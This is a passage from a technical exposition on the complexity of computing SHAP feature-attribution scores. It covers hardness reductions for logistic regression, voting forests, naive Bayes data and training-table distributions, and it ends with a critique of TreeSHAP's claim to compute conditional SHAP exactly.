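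m must be large enough that the approximation error doesn't change the final value of P. Van den Broeck and colleagues allow each pair an error of at most 2^(−n−3), so the estimate of P is off by at most 1/8, and rounding it to the nearest integer gives P exactly. Setting m = 2(n + 4) is sufficient. The weights then take only slightly more digits to write than the numbers themselves, so the reduction runs in polynomial time. With three numbers, m is 14. The mean is then 0.3750 for 1, 1, 2 and 0.4999 for 1, 1, 4, and the estimates of P are 2.000 and 0.002.

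Deciding whether the numbers can be divided into two equal groups requires the last digits of the mean, because a single such division lowers E[F] by only 2^(−n), which is less than 10^(−18) for 60 numbers. The theorem is therefore about computing the mean exactly, or to about n binary digits. Being able to estimate the mean roughly from random inputs does not contradict it.

### From the mean to the scores

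By the efficiency identity, a fast algorithm for the Shapley scores would also compute E[F], and so count exact splits.

In both examples, F is nearly 1 at the instance (1, 1, 1). For large m, the logistic regression built from 1, 1, 2 outputs 1 if x₃ = 1 and at least one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. Its scores at this instance approach 1/12, 1/12 and 11/24, which sum to 5/8, so the mean is 1 − 5/8 = 3/8. The one built from 1, 1, 4 outputs x₃. Its scores approach 0, 0 and 1/2, so the mean is 1/2.

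The hardness result also applies to every class of models that contains logistic regression. Van den Broeck and colleagues list neural networks with sigmoid activations, in which each neuron is a logistic regression, and naive Bayes classifiers, whose predicted class probability has the same form. In the second case, naive Bayes is the predictor, and its input features are still independent.

### Why linear regression escapes

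The mean of a sum is the sum of the means. If we drop σ from the construction and keep the weights, the mean output under uniform inputs is

w₀ + (w₁ + … + wₙ)/2 = −m(c + 1/2) + mc = −m/2.

The mean of the linear part is the same for every list of n numbers, and it is −7 in both examples, so it contains no information about exact splits. Applying σ to this mean does not help either, since σ(−7) is about 0.001, far from both 3/8 and 1/2. The mean of σ depends on how the weighted sum is distributed around its mean, and the sum can take up to 2ⁿ different values.

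The weighted sum takes that many values only if the weights are large. Suppose we have 30 numbers, none above 100. There are more than a billion subsets, but their sums all lie between 0 and 3,000. We can go through the numbers one at a time and record how many subsets reach each possible sum. Each number k takes one pass over the table, because the new count for a sum s is the old count for s plus the old count for s − k. The final table gives the distribution of the weighted sum, from which we can compute the mean of any function of that sum.

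Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove a general version of this contrast in *Additive Models Explained*. They study generalized additive models, which replace each term w_i x_i with an arbitrary function of one feature, such as a smooth curve or a small neural network. If the features are independent and each has a fixed, finite set of possible values, computing the SHAP scores of the sum takes polynomial time, but computing them for a classifier that outputs 1 when the sum is at least 0 is #P-complete. The classifier's scores can be computed in polynomial time if the weights are written in unary and the sum stays polynomially bounded. Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest rounding a model's coefficients to fewer digits. The scores are then exact for the rounded model, which may classify some inputs differently from the original.

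The first result depends on being able to list each feature's values. If a feature can be any n-bit integer and its function is a neural network or a boosted tree ensemble, computing the scores is #P-complete even for the plain sum. Linearity still splits the mean into one mean per feature, but each is now a sum of exponentially many terms. The problem is tractable when the functions are cubic splines, because their means can be calculated analytically.

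### Formulas in CNF and DNF

For a Boolean function under uniform inputs, the mean is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ. Arenas and colleagues combine this with the efficiency identity:

number of satisfying assignments = 2ⁿ · ( F(x) − φ₁ − … − φₙ ).

Computing the scores is therefore at least as hard as counting satisfying assignments. This is unsurprising for CNF formulas, since even deciding whether a satisfying assignment exists is NP-hard. But counting can be hard even when finding a satisfying assignment is easy, as it is for DNF formulas. A DNF formula is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of variables or their negations. Any term that does not contain both a variable and its negation can be made true, which satisfies the whole formula. Counting the satisfying assignments exactly is still #P-hard, although good relative approximations exist.

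The mean is hard to compute because terms can overlap. For example, the logistic regression for 1, 1, 2 approximates (x₁ AND x₃) OR (x₂ AND x₃). Each term is true with probability 1/4, but the function's mean is 3/8, not 1/2, because the input (1, 1, 1) satisfies both terms. Two terms have only one overlap to subtract, but with t terms, correcting the sum by inclusion-exclusion can involve 2^t − 1 intersections.

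Van den Broeck and colleagues point out that the problem stays #P-hard even for very restricted formulas, including CNF formulas in which each clause is an OR of two unnegated variables. Setting every variable to 1 satisfies such a formula, so again only the counting is difficult.

Overlap also explains why the circuit algorithm for SHAP needs determinism. De Morgan's laws turn any circuit into one with only OR and NOT gates, which is trivially decomposable because it has no AND gates. As Arenas and colleagues observe, an algorithm that did not need determinism would therefore count the satisfying assignments of arbitrary circuits.

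### Trees that vote and trees that add

Van den Broeck and colleagues list random forests among the tractable models, assuming that a forest adds or averages the outputs of its trees. Huang and Marques-Silva showed in *Updates on the Complexity of SHAP Scores* that computing SHAP scores is #P-hard for forests that classify by majority or weighted vote, even with uniform inputs. Most publicly available implementations classify this way.

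The reduction starts from a CNF formula with t clauses. For each clause, it builds a tree that outputs 1 exactly when the clause is true. The tree tests the clause's variables one after another and stops as soon as one makes the clause true. The reduction then adds t − 1 trees that always output 0. If all clauses are true, class 1 wins the vote t to t − 1. If any clause is false, at least t trees vote for class 0, so class 0 wins. The forest therefore computes the formula, and its mean gives the number of satisfying assignments.

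Their example has three clauses:

(x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR x₃) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₂ OR NOT x₃) AND (x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃).

The forest has five trees. The three clauses each exclude one of the eight inputs, (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), so five inputs satisfy the formula and the mean of the majority vote is 5/8. If the forest instead averages the outputs of the same five trees, the mean is easy to compute. Each clause tree outputs 1 with probability 7/8, so the mean is (3 · 7/8)/5 = 21/40. But every formula with three clauses on three distinct variables each has this mean, however many satisfying assignments it has. The number of satisfying assignments can't be recovered from this mean, for the same reason that the exact splits can't be recovered from the linear part of the logistic regression. The same forest can therefore be easy or hard to explain, depending on whether the output is the share of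 votes or the winning class.

Small weights make logistic regression tractable but not voting forests, since all votes in this construction have weight 1. Small trees do not help either, because a tree with only three tests can represent a clause with three variables. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove that SHAP remains #P-hard even when every member of the ensemble has constant size.

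Reducing the number of trees helps. An input reaches one leaf in every tree, so k trees with at most m leaves each have at most m^k combinations of leaves. Each combination fixes the values of certain features. The probability of a combination is zero if two of its leaves require different values for the same feature. Otherwise, if the features are independent, it is the product of the probabilities of the fixed values. Adding the probabilities of all combinations in which class 1 wins gives the mean. Three trees of 50 leaves have 125,000 combinations, and each further tree multiplies the number by 50. Reducing the number of classifiers does not help in the same way for ensembles of linear classifiers, because computing the scores is already #P-complete for a single linear classifier.

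### Hardness without a distribution

In baseline SHAP, each coalition value takes only one evaluation of F. Marzouk and colleagues proved that baseline SHAP is still intractable for voting tree ensembles, sigmoid networks and recurrent networks with ReLU activations (which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise).

The proof for voting trees is a reduction from 3-SAT, which asks whether a CNF formula with three literals per clause has a satisfying assignment. It uses the forest above with one more feature, xₙ₊₁. The tree for each clause now outputs 1 only if the clause is true and xₙ₊₁ = 1, so the forest outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true and xₙ₊₁ = 1. In the instance to be explained, all features equal 1, and in the reference input, all equal 0. A coalition S of the first n features corresponds to the assignment that sets the variables in S to 1 and all others to 0.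 When xₙ₊₁ joins S, the output rises from 0 to 1 if this assignment satisfies the formula, and otherwise stays at 0.

The coalitions S correspond one-to-one with the 2ⁿ assignments. Every Shapley weight is positive, so the score of xₙ₊₁ is positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and deciding whether it exceeds 0 is NP-hard. In the three-clause example, two of the five satisfying assignments have a single 1, two have two 1s, and one has three. With four features, the weights for these sizes are 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, so the score is 2/12 + 2/12 + 1/4 = 7/12. Each coalition value is trivial to compute, but summing over all coalitions amounts to searching for a satisfying assignment.

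Baseline SHAP is hard even for a sigmoid network with a single neuron, and therefore for logistic regression. The reduction uses weighted voting, where a coalition of players wins if its members' votes reach a quota. A player is a dummy if joining never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. With votes 1, 1 and 4 and a quota of 4, the players with one vote are dummies. With votes 1, 1 and 2 and a quota of 3, they are not, because either can reach the quota with the third player. Deciding whether a player is a dummy is coNP-complete, so deciding whether some losing coalition would win if the player joined is NP-complete.

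A neuron with large weights approximates the rule for winning when its inputs are 1 for the members of a coalition and 0 for everyone else. If the player is a dummy, joining a coalition changes the output by at most a tiny amount, so the player's baseline score is tiny. Otherwise, joining at least one coalition changes the output by nearly 1, so the score is at least about as large as the smallest Shapley weight. Marzouk and colleagues make the weights large enough to separate the two cases. A recurrent ReLU network can reproduce the rule exactly by keeping a running total of the votes and comparing it with the quota at the end.

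### Width and depth in binarized networks

Large weights make a single sigmoid neuron hard to explain. Binarized neural networks cannot have them, because all their weights and activations are −1 or +1. Each neuron in effect counts the inputs that match the sign of their weights, and outputs +1 if the count reaches a threshold R. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) analyses how the computational complexity of interventional SHAP, which equals conditional SHAP for independent features, depends on the shape of such a network.

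The scores are NP-hard to compute even when the depth is constant, because a network with a single hidden layer can encode any CNF formula. If the width (the number of neurons per layer) is constant, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for networks of any depth.

The reason is easiest to see for independent features. We read the inputs one at a time and keep a running count for each of the W neurons in the first layer. A count can stop at R, since nothing above the threshold changes the neuron's output, so there are at most (R + 1)^W combinations of counts. We update the probability of each combination after each input. The final counts determine the first layer's activations, and therefore the network's output. This gives the mean output under any product distribution, and hence the scores. Marzouk and colleagues use a more general conversion into a chain of tensors, which also covers some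 distributions with dependent features. Their conversion takes time R^W multiplied by a polynomial in the depth, the number of inputs and the number of values per input.

Even a network of constant width can require a lot of computation, because R may be as large as the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and five neurons per layer, thresholds near 1,000 allow about 10¹⁵ combinations of counts. If no threshold exceeds 3, there are at most 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. When both the width and the thresholds are bounded, the degree of the polynomial no longer grows with the width.

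### Inference about inputs and inference about outputs

In the logistic regression example, the hard quantity is E[F], the value of the empty coalition, so the difficulty arises before any Shapley weights are applied. We can restate it as an inference problem by adding the predicted label Y to the model, with Pr(Y = 1 | x) = F(x). E[F] is then the marginal probability Pr(Y = 1). Every marginal and conditional probability of the features alone is still easy to compute, and so is Pr(Y = 1 | x) for a complete input, but Pr(Y = 1) is #P-hard. If F instead returns the value of one feature, Y is a copy of that feature, and Pr(Y = 1) is as easy to compute as any other marginal.

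## A one-feature model on naive Bayes data, where a simple function is not enough

Let F(x) = x₀, which returns one binary feature, and let the instance have x₀ = 1. If the features are independent, X₀ receives a SHAP score of 1 − Pr(X₀ = 1) and every other feature receives 0, so the scores need almost no computation. Now suppose the features follow a naive Bayes distribution in which X₀ is the root and the parent of n other features. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that deciding whether the SHAP score of X₀ exceeds a given threshold is then NP-hard.

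Inference in this model is easy. Because the root is binary, computing any marginal or conditional probability takes a number of arithmetic operations linear in n. For logistic regression, the scores were hard to compute because the efficiency identity relates them to E[F], which was itself hard to compute. That argument doesn't apply here because E[F] is Pr(X₀ = 1), one of the model's parameters. We know in advance that the n + 1 scores add up to 1 − Pr(X₀ = 1), but it is hard to compute how this total divides among the features.

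### The score as an average of posteriors

Suppose X₀ records whether a patient has a disease, and X₁, …, Xₙ are the results of n tests that are independent once we know the patient's condition. In the instance, the patient has the disease and all tests are positive. A coalition S without X₀ is then a set of positive tests, and its value is the posterior Pr(X₀ = 1 | x_S), the probability of disease given those results. When X₀ joins, the value rises to 1. The score of X₀ is therefore

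φ₀ = Σ_S a_|S| · ( 1 − Pr(X₀ = 1 | x_S) ), with a_k = k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!,

where S ranges over all sets of tests. The weights sum to 1, so

φ₀ = 1 − Σ_S a_|S| · Pr(X₀ = 1 | x_S).

Bayes' rule gives each posterior. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. A positive test multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio

r_i = Pr(X_i = 1 | X₀ = 1) / Pr(X_i = 1 | X₀ = 0).

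If w₀ is the logarithm of the prior odds and w_i = log r_i, the logarithms add up, and the logistic function σ turns the sum back into a probability:

Pr(X₀ = 1 | x_S) = σ( w₀ + Σ_{i∈S} w_i ).

For example, suppose the prior probability is 1/2 and there are two tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The posterior is 1/2 with no test, 2/3 with one and 4/5 with both. The empty set has weight 1/3, each of the two one-test sets has weight 1/6, and the set of both tests has weight 1/3. The weighted sum is therefore 1/6 + 2/9 + 4/15 = 59/90, and φ₀ = 31/90.

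The posterior is a logistic regression whose inputs indicate which tests belong to S. The predictor here is trivial, and the logistic function comes from conditioning on the tests. In the earlier hardness proof, the logistic function was part of the predictor, and the distribution was trivial.

### Number partitioning again

The proof reuses the number partitioning problem. Given natural numbers k₁, …, kₙ with total 2c, Van den Broeck and colleagues choose the prior and the likelihood ratios so that

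w₀ = −m(c + 1/2), w_i = m·k_i.

These are the weights of the earlier logistic regression. Only the ratios matter, so we can set Pr(X_i = 1 | X₀ = 1) to 1/2 for every test and adjust Pr(X_i = 1 | X₀ = 0). For large m, the posterior given S is close to 1 if the numbers in S add up to more than c, and close to 0 otherwise.

As before, we pair each set S with its complement among the n tests. The average is no longer uniform, but the pairing still works because a_k = a_{n−k}, which gives both members of a pair the same weight. An exact split again adds almost nothing to the weighted sum, and every other pair adds about a_|S|. Since the weights of all sets sum to 1, counting each pair once gives a total weight of 1/2. Hence

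φ₀ ≈ 1/2 + (the sum of a_|S| over all pairs that are exact splits).

To turn this into a proof, we need a threshold that separates the two cases. Let ε = 2σ(−m/2). The two posteriors sum to ε in an exact split and to a number between 1 − ε and 1 + ε in every other pair.

- If there is no exact split, the weighted sum is at least (1 − ε)/2, so φ₀ ≤ (1 + ε)/2.
- If there is an exact split of size k, the weighted sum is at most (1/2 − a_k)(1 + ε) + a_k ε = (1 + ε)/2 − a_k, so φ₀ ≥ (1 − ε)/2 + a_k.

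The second bound is above the first if ε is smaller than a_k. We therefore choose m so that ε is below every weight. Then φ₀ exceeds t = (1 + ε)/2 if and only if the numbers have an exact split. Every weight is at least 1/((n + 1)·2ⁿ), and ε is less than 2e^(−m/2), so m only has to grow roughly in proportion to n.

### The lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 4

The original construction uses powers of e^m, but powers of two also work and keep all the probabilities rational. If we replace e^m with 2¹⁰, the list 1, 1, 2 gives prior odds of 2^(−25), or about one in 34 million, and likelihood ratios of 2¹⁰, 2¹⁰ and 2²⁰. The list 1, 1, 4 gives prior odds of 2^(−35) and likelihood ratios of 2¹⁰, 2¹⁰ and 2⁴⁰. With three tests, the weights for coalitions of size 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4.

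| Pair of coalitions | Weight of each | Posteriors for 1, 1, 2 | Posteriors for 1, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no tests; all three | 1/4 | 0.000 and 1.000 | 0.000 and 1.000 |
| X₁; X₂ and X₃ | 1/12 | 0.000 and 0.970 | 0.000 and 1.000 |
| X₂; X₁ and X₃ | 1/12 | 0.000 and 0.970 | 0.000 and 1.000 |
| X₃; X₁ and X₂ | 1/12 | 0.030 and 0.030 | 0.970 and 0.000 |

The last pair is an exact split for 1, 1, 2, since 2 = 1 + 1. The score of X₀ is 0.5833 for this list and 0.5025 for 1, 1, 4. With ε = 2/33, the threshold is 35/66, about 0.530, which lies between the two scores. As m grows, the scores approach 1/2 + 1/12 = 7/12 and 1/2, respectively.

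In the same limit, the tests for the numbers 1, 1 and 2 receive scores of 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, while those for 1, 1 and 4 receive 0, 0 and 1/2. Adding the score of X₀ brings each list's total to 1, as the efficiency identity requires when the prior probability is close to 0. Because the totals are equal, only how they are divided among the scores shows whether there is an exact split.

### Why the division matters

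A posterior is the quotient Pr(X₀ = 1, x_S) / Pr(x_S). Without the division, the sum over coalitions would be easy. Let p_i = Pr(X_i = 1 | X₀ = 1). Then

Σ_S a_|S| · Pr(X₀ = 1, x_S) = Pr(X₀ = 1) · Σ_k a_k · e_k(p₁, …, pₙ),

where e_k is the elementary symmetric polynomial of degree k, the sum of all products of k different p_i. These n + 1 numbers are the coefficients of (1 + p₁z)(1 + p₂z) ⋯ (1 + pₙz), and multiplying out the brackets one at a time takes about n² steps. In the construction above, every p_i is 1/2, so for three tests the sum is 15/32 times the prior probability. The factor 15/32 is the same for 1, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 4, because the individual numbers k_i affect only the probabilities given X₀ = 0, which appear only in the denominators.

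Summing the denominators would be easy too. With q_i = Pr(X_i = 1 | X₀ = 0),

Pr(x_S) = Pr(X₀ = 1) · Π_{i∈S} p_i + Pr(X₀ = 0) · Π_{i∈S} q_i,

and each product leads to elementary symmetric polynomials. But we need the sum of the quotients, and this can't be computed from the sum of the numerators and the sum of the denominators.

When the features are independent, the denominator Pr(x_S) is a single product, so we can divide feature by feature. Under naive Bayes, it is a sum of two different products, and its reciprocal does not split into one factor per feature.

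The example with two tests confirms this. If the posterior were a constant times one factor for each test in S, the value with no tests times the value with both would equal the product of the two values with one test. But the first product is 1/2 · 4/5 = 2/5, and the second is 2/3 · 2/3 = 4/9.

Explaining the log-odds instead of the probability removes the obstacle, because each test then adds w_i regardless of which others are in the coalition. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé, 2023) uses this to explain a classifier that predicts the root from the other features. A feature's score is its log-likelihood ratio at the instance's value, minus the average of that ratio under the feature's marginal distribution. Because the average uses the marginal distribution, these are interventional scores of the log-odds. Computing all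 of them takes time linear in the total number of possible values across the features.

With two classes, subtracting the average from a feature's contribution shifts it by the same amount for every instance. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) concludes that replacing raw log-odds contributions with Shapley scores leaves the distances between instances' explanations unchanged.

### Other distributions and other functions

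The theorem also applies to every class of distributions that can represent naive Bayes models. The graph of a naive Bayes model is a star with X₀ at the centre, so it has treewidth 1. Computing SHAP is therefore NP-hard for Bayesian networks of bounded treewidth, although computing marginals in such networks takes polynomial time. SHAP is also NP-hard for Markov networks, which define a distribution as a normalized product of nonnegative factors. A Markov network can represent a naive Bayes model with n factors, each depending on X₀ and one test.

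Decomposable probabilistic circuits are also on the list. A circuit for a naive Bayes model has one sum gate with a branch for each value of X₀, and each branch multiplies n + 1 single-variable distributions. This circuit is also deterministic, because every input has positive probability in at most one branch. A deterministic and decomposable predictor is easy to explain when features are independent, but these properties in the distribution are not enough to make even F(x) = x₀ easy to explain.

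The hardness result applies to any class of predictors that contains a function depending only on X₀. Such a function has two different outputs, c₀ and c₁, so F(x) = c₀ + (c₁ − c₀)x₀. By linearity, its score for X₀ is c₁ − c₀ times the score in the theorem. A decision tree that tests only X₀ is such a function, and so is a linear regression whose only nonzero weight is on x₀. A logistic regression with weight 1 on x₀ and no other weights outputs 0.5 or about 0.731, so its score is 0.231 times the theorem's. All the predictors that are easy to explain under independence therefore become hard to explain under naive Bayes.

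The function also does not have to return the root. Van den Broeck and colleagues attach a chain of two exact copies of X₀ to it and let F return the second copy. X₀ and the first copy become latent, meaning they belong to the distribution but not to the features that receive scores. The visible features have the same joint distribution as before, so their scores are the same.

These corollaries concern whole classes of distributions, and some members of a class can still be easy. A Markov chain also has treewidth 1, but *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (2024) proves that conditional SHAP can be computed in polynomial time for decision trees when the data follow a Markov chain.

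### From NP-hardness to #P-hardness

The original theorem shows that the threshold problem is NP-hard, and Marzouk and colleagues describe it that way. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) states that computing the scores is #P-hard for trivial models under naive Bayes. It cites the 2022 journal version of the theorem for the intractability and gives no new proof. The paper itself studies asymmetric scores, which can be easy to compute on the same distributions.

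A small change to the reduction does give #P-hardness. The score of X₀ reveals the total weight of the exact splits, but not their number, because splits of different sizes have different weights. We can remove this ambiguity by making all splits the same size. Choose a number K greater than the total 2c, and replace each k_i by the two numbers K·4^i + k_i and K·4^i. For 1, 1, 2 with K = 5 and i running from 0 to 2, the new list is

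6, 5, 21, 20, 82, 80.

Half of its total is 107. A subset can reach this sum only by taking exactly one number from each pair, since the large parts must add up to 5 · (1 + 4 + 16) = 105. The remaining 2 must come from an exact split of the original list. The only subsets that work are 6 + 21 + 80 and 5 + 20 + 82, which correspond to the two exact splits of 1, 1, 2.

In general, the new list has 2n numbers and as many exact splits as the old one, all of size n. If P is the number of exact splits and a = n! n! / (2n + 1)! is their common weight, then φ₀ ≈ 1/2 + aP/2. In the example, a = 1/140 and P = 2, so the score is about 1/2 + 1/140. An m roughly proportional to n is large enough that rounding (2φ₀ − 1)/a to the nearest integer gives P. Since counting exact splits is #P-hard, computing the score is too.

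### Very uneven probabilities

Both reductions need extreme likelihood ratios. A number k_i with 60 binary digits can be as large as 10¹⁸, and the corresponding ratio e^(m·k_i) would take more than 10¹⁸ digits to write out. The reductions therefore run in polynomial time only if the model stores its probabilities compactly, for example as logarithms. Van den Broeck and colleagues assume rational parameters but do not discuss how to write them down. Logistic regression does not have this problem because its weights are already on the logarithmic scale.

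If all the log-likelihood ratios are small integer multiples of one unit u, so that w_i = u·k_i, we can compute the score exactly. The posterior then depends only on the sum of the k_i in the coalition, and the Shapley weight depends only on the coalition's size. Let N(k, s) be the number of coalitions with size k and sum s. We start with N(0, 0) = 1 and add the tests one at a time:

new N(k, s) = N(k, s) + N(k − 1, s − k_i).

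After the last test,

φ₀ = 1 − Σ_{k,s} a_k · N(k, s) · σ(w₀ + u·s).

For the numbers 1, 1 and 2, the nonzero entries are N(0, 0) = 1, N(1, 1) = 2, N(1, 2) = 1, N(2, 2) = 1, N(2, 3) = 2 and N(3, 4) = 1. For 30 tests with numbers between 1 and 100, the table has at most 31 · 3,001 = 93,031 entries, while there are more than a billion coalitions. The similar method for logistic regression only had to track the sum, because all inputs had equal weight.

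If the root is binary and the likelihood ratios are written as ordinary fractions, the score is easy to approximate even if the log-ratios have no common unit. The logarithm of a nonzero fraction with d digits in its numerator and denominator has size at most proportional to d, so all the log-odds lie in an interval of polynomial length. There we can approximate σ by a constant plus a sum of waves e^(iωy), where i is the imaginary unit, y is the log-odds and ω is a frequency. Because σ is so smooth, the number of waves grows only polynomially with the length of the interval and the number of correct digits we want. At y = w₀ + Σ w_j, each wave is a product with one factor per test, so elementary symmetric polynomials again give the sum over coalitions. We can therefore compute the score to polynomially many digits in polynomial time, which means that with a binary root the hardness depends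 on likelihood ratios too extreme to write out as fractions.

A root with many values needs no such ratios. Take a table with m rows, let X₀ be the number of a row chosen uniformly at random, and let X₁, …, Xₙ be the entries of that row. Given the row number, every entry is fixed, so this is a naive Bayes distribution whose only probabilities are 0, 1 and 1/m. Let F output 1 if X₀ is the instance's row and 0 otherwise. The value of a coalition S without X₀ is 1 divided by the number of rows that agree with the instance on S. Van den Broeck and colleagues show in their analysis of datasets that averaging these reciprocals over all coalitions is #P-hard.

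## The training data as the distribution

Training a predictor usually does not produce a model of the data distribution, so practitioners often use the empirical distribution of the training table instead. A table with m rows gives positive probability to at most m inputs, whereas a naive Bayes model with n binary features can do so for all 2ⁿ. Any coalition value can be computed in one pass over the table. Yet Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing conditional SHAP on such tables is #P-hard, even for a function that returns the value of one feature. Their theorem also refuted a claim about TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for explaining decision trees.

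### Counting the rows that match

Suppose the table has n binary columns and its first row, the instance, is all 1s. F outputs 1 on the first row and 0 on all the others. A row matches a coalition S if it has a 1 in every column of S. If ℓ rows match, v(S) is 1/ℓ, as in the row-number example above.

Let a(ℓ, k) be the number of coalitions of size k that exactly ℓ rows match. The coalition values of size k then add up to

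v_k = Σ_ℓ a(ℓ, k) / ℓ.

Suppose the training data has three rows, 111, 110 and 011. Fixing x₁ to its value in the first row leaves 111 and 110, fixing x₃ the same way leaves 111 and 011, and fixing x₂ rules out nothing. The only pair that singles out the first row is {1, 3}.

| Size k | a(1, k) | a(2, k) | a(3, k) | v_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2/2 + 1/3 = 4/3 |
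| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 + 2/2 = 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scores are 1/3 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and 1/3 for x₃, and they sum to F(x) − E[F] = 2/3.

There are only about m·n of these counts, but each can cover an enormous number of coalitions. As under naive Bayes, the difficulty comes from the division. The sum of ℓ · a(ℓ, k) over ℓ, which involves no division, is easy to compute because a row with t ones adds C(t, k) to it.

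### A formula with the same counts

The hardness proof turns the table into a Boolean formula. It has a variable U_i for each row and a variable V_j for each column, and every 0 in the table, at row i and column j, contributes the clause U_i OR V_j. Van den Broeck and colleagues call this a positive, partitioned 2CNF formula, because no variable is negated and every clause joins a row variable to a column variable. The example has zeros in row 2, column 3, and in row 3, column 1, so its formula is

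(U₂ OR V₃) AND (U₃ OR V₁).

To count the satisfying assignments, look at the variables that equal 0. Let T be the set of rows with U_i = 0 and S the set of columns with V_j = 0. A clause fails only if both its variables are 0. The formula is therefore true exactly when the table has no 0 where a row of T crosses a column of S, which means that every row of T matches S. If ℓ rows match S, then T can be any of their 2^ℓ subsets, and so

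number of satisfying assignments = Σ_{k,ℓ} a(ℓ, k) · 2^ℓ.

In the example, the four sizes contribute 8, 16, 10 and 2, for a total of 36. A direct count gives the same total. Each of the two clauses allows three of the four settings of its two variables, and U₁ and V₂ can each take either value, so there are 3 · 3 · 4 = 36 satisfying assignments.

The SHAP scores combine the same counts, with 1/ℓ in place of 2^ℓ. Provan and Ball proved in 1983 that counting the satisfying assignments of these formulas is #P-hard. The remaining step is to convert one kind of sum into the other, which can be done in either direction.

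### From the formula to the scores

Suppose we can compute the probability that the formula is true when its variables are independent. Let each row variable be 0 with odds of r to 1, and each column variable be 0 with odds of c to 1. The counting argument then gives

(1 + r)^m (1 + c)^n · Pr(formula is true) = Σ_{k,ℓ} a(ℓ, k) (1 + r)^ℓ c^k.

Setting r = c = 1 gives the previous identity. The right-hand side is a polynomial in two variables, so its values at (m + 1)(n + 1) suitable points determine every a(ℓ, k), much as interpolation recovered the coefficients for independent features. We then get v₀, …, vₙ from the counts.

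This handles a function that marks one row. Any other F is a weighted sum of such functions on the table, and the scores are linear in F. When a marked row differs from the instance in column j, any coalition that includes j has value 0, so we can remove j from the calculation by setting V_j to 1. Similarly, setting U_i to 1 removes row i. We need this for coalitions that already contain the feature being scored, because they exclude every row that disagrees with the instance on that feature.

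### From the scores to the formula

The other direction proves hardness. Suppose a fast algorithm computes SHAP scores on any table. To get the counts for a formula's table of zeros and ones, we run the algorithm on many modified tables, because a single run returns only a weighted combination of the counts.

Each modified table has a row of ones at the top, which serves as the instance, and an extra column X₀ that contains a 1 in that row only. The function to explain is F(x) = x₀. A coalition without X₀ has value 1/ℓ if ℓ rows match it, and the value rises to 1 when X₀ joins. Hence

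φ₀ = Σ_k [ k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)! ] · ( C(n, k) − v_k ).

For the three rows above, this gives φ₀ = 7/18.

To find the individual v_k, we add z copies of the column X₀. A coalition that contains a copy already determines F, so X₀ adds nothing to it. The other coalitions keep their values, but their weights change to k! (n + z − k)! / (n + z + 1)!. In the example, one copy lowers the score of X₀ from 7/18 to 1/4. The scores for z = 0, …, n give n + 1 linear equations, which have a unique solution for v₀, …, vₙ. Van den Broeck and colleagues instead add columns of zeros and ones, with the same result.

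To split each v_k into counts, we vary the number of rows of ones. With Γ of them on top of the formula's own m rows, a coalition that ℓ of the m rows match has ℓ + Γ matches in total, so

v_k = Σ_{ℓ=0}^{m} a(ℓ, k) / (ℓ + Γ).

Setting Γ = 1, …, m + 1 gives m + 1 equations for each k. Their coefficients form a Cauchy matrix, which is always invertible. In the example, the first row has no zeros and adds no clause, so we can treat 110 and 011 as the formula's own rows. For k = 1, the values of v₁ with one, two and three rows of ones are 4/3, 11/12 and 7/10, and the only solution is a(0, 1) = 0, a(1, 1) = 2 and a(2, 1) = 1. These counts are correct, since the middle column matches both rows and the other two columns match one row each.

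In total, (m + 1)(n + 1) tables of polynomial size are enough to recover all the counts, and therefore the number of satisfying assignments.

### Tables that are easy

The proof needs tables with many rows and many columns. With 20 columns, there are about a million coalitions, and a computer can go through them all. With 20 rows and any number of columns, we can add the columns one at a time and record how many coalitions of each size leave each set of rows. There are at most 2²⁰ such sets, or about a million.

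Scores are also easy to compute for tables without repeated values, but they are of little use. Suppose every column contains measurements so precise that no other row shares the instance's value. Fixing any one feature then leaves only the instance's row, so v(S) = F(x) for every nonempty S. In any ordering, the first feature added accounts for the entire change from E[F] to F(x), so every feature gets the same score, (F(x) − E[F])/n, even if F ignores it.

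### The claim about TreeSHAP

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP for decision trees and sums of trees, with the value of a coalition defined as the conditional expectation E[F | x_S]. According to the paper, the algorithm cut the time for exact scores from the order of T·L·2^M to T·L·D², for M features and T trees with at most L leaves and depth D. It took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction of 1,000 trees of depth 10 over 100 features. Lundberg and a larger team repeated the claim in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), where the abstract describes the "first polynomial time algorithm to compute optimal explanations based on game theory".

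TreeSHAP computes a coalition value by walking down the tree. At a node that tests a feature in S, it follows the instance's branch. At any other node it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by its share of the training rows that reached the node. A leaf's weight is a product with one factor for each feature on its path, which lets the algorithm process all coalitions together, tracking only their sizes. But the share used at a node doesn't account for the instance's values of any features in S that the tree tests further down, and these values change the correct share if the features are dependent.

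A GitHub user pointed out the error in a comment titled *TreeSHAP is not exact*, on an online textbook that had called the algorithm exact. The user built a dataset and a one-tree model that both stayed the same when the two features' names were swapped, yet TreeSHAP gave the features different scores. Lundberg replied that there are causal arguments for deliberately breaking the dependence between features. Those arguments support using a different value function, but they don't make TreeSHAP exact for conditional SHAP.

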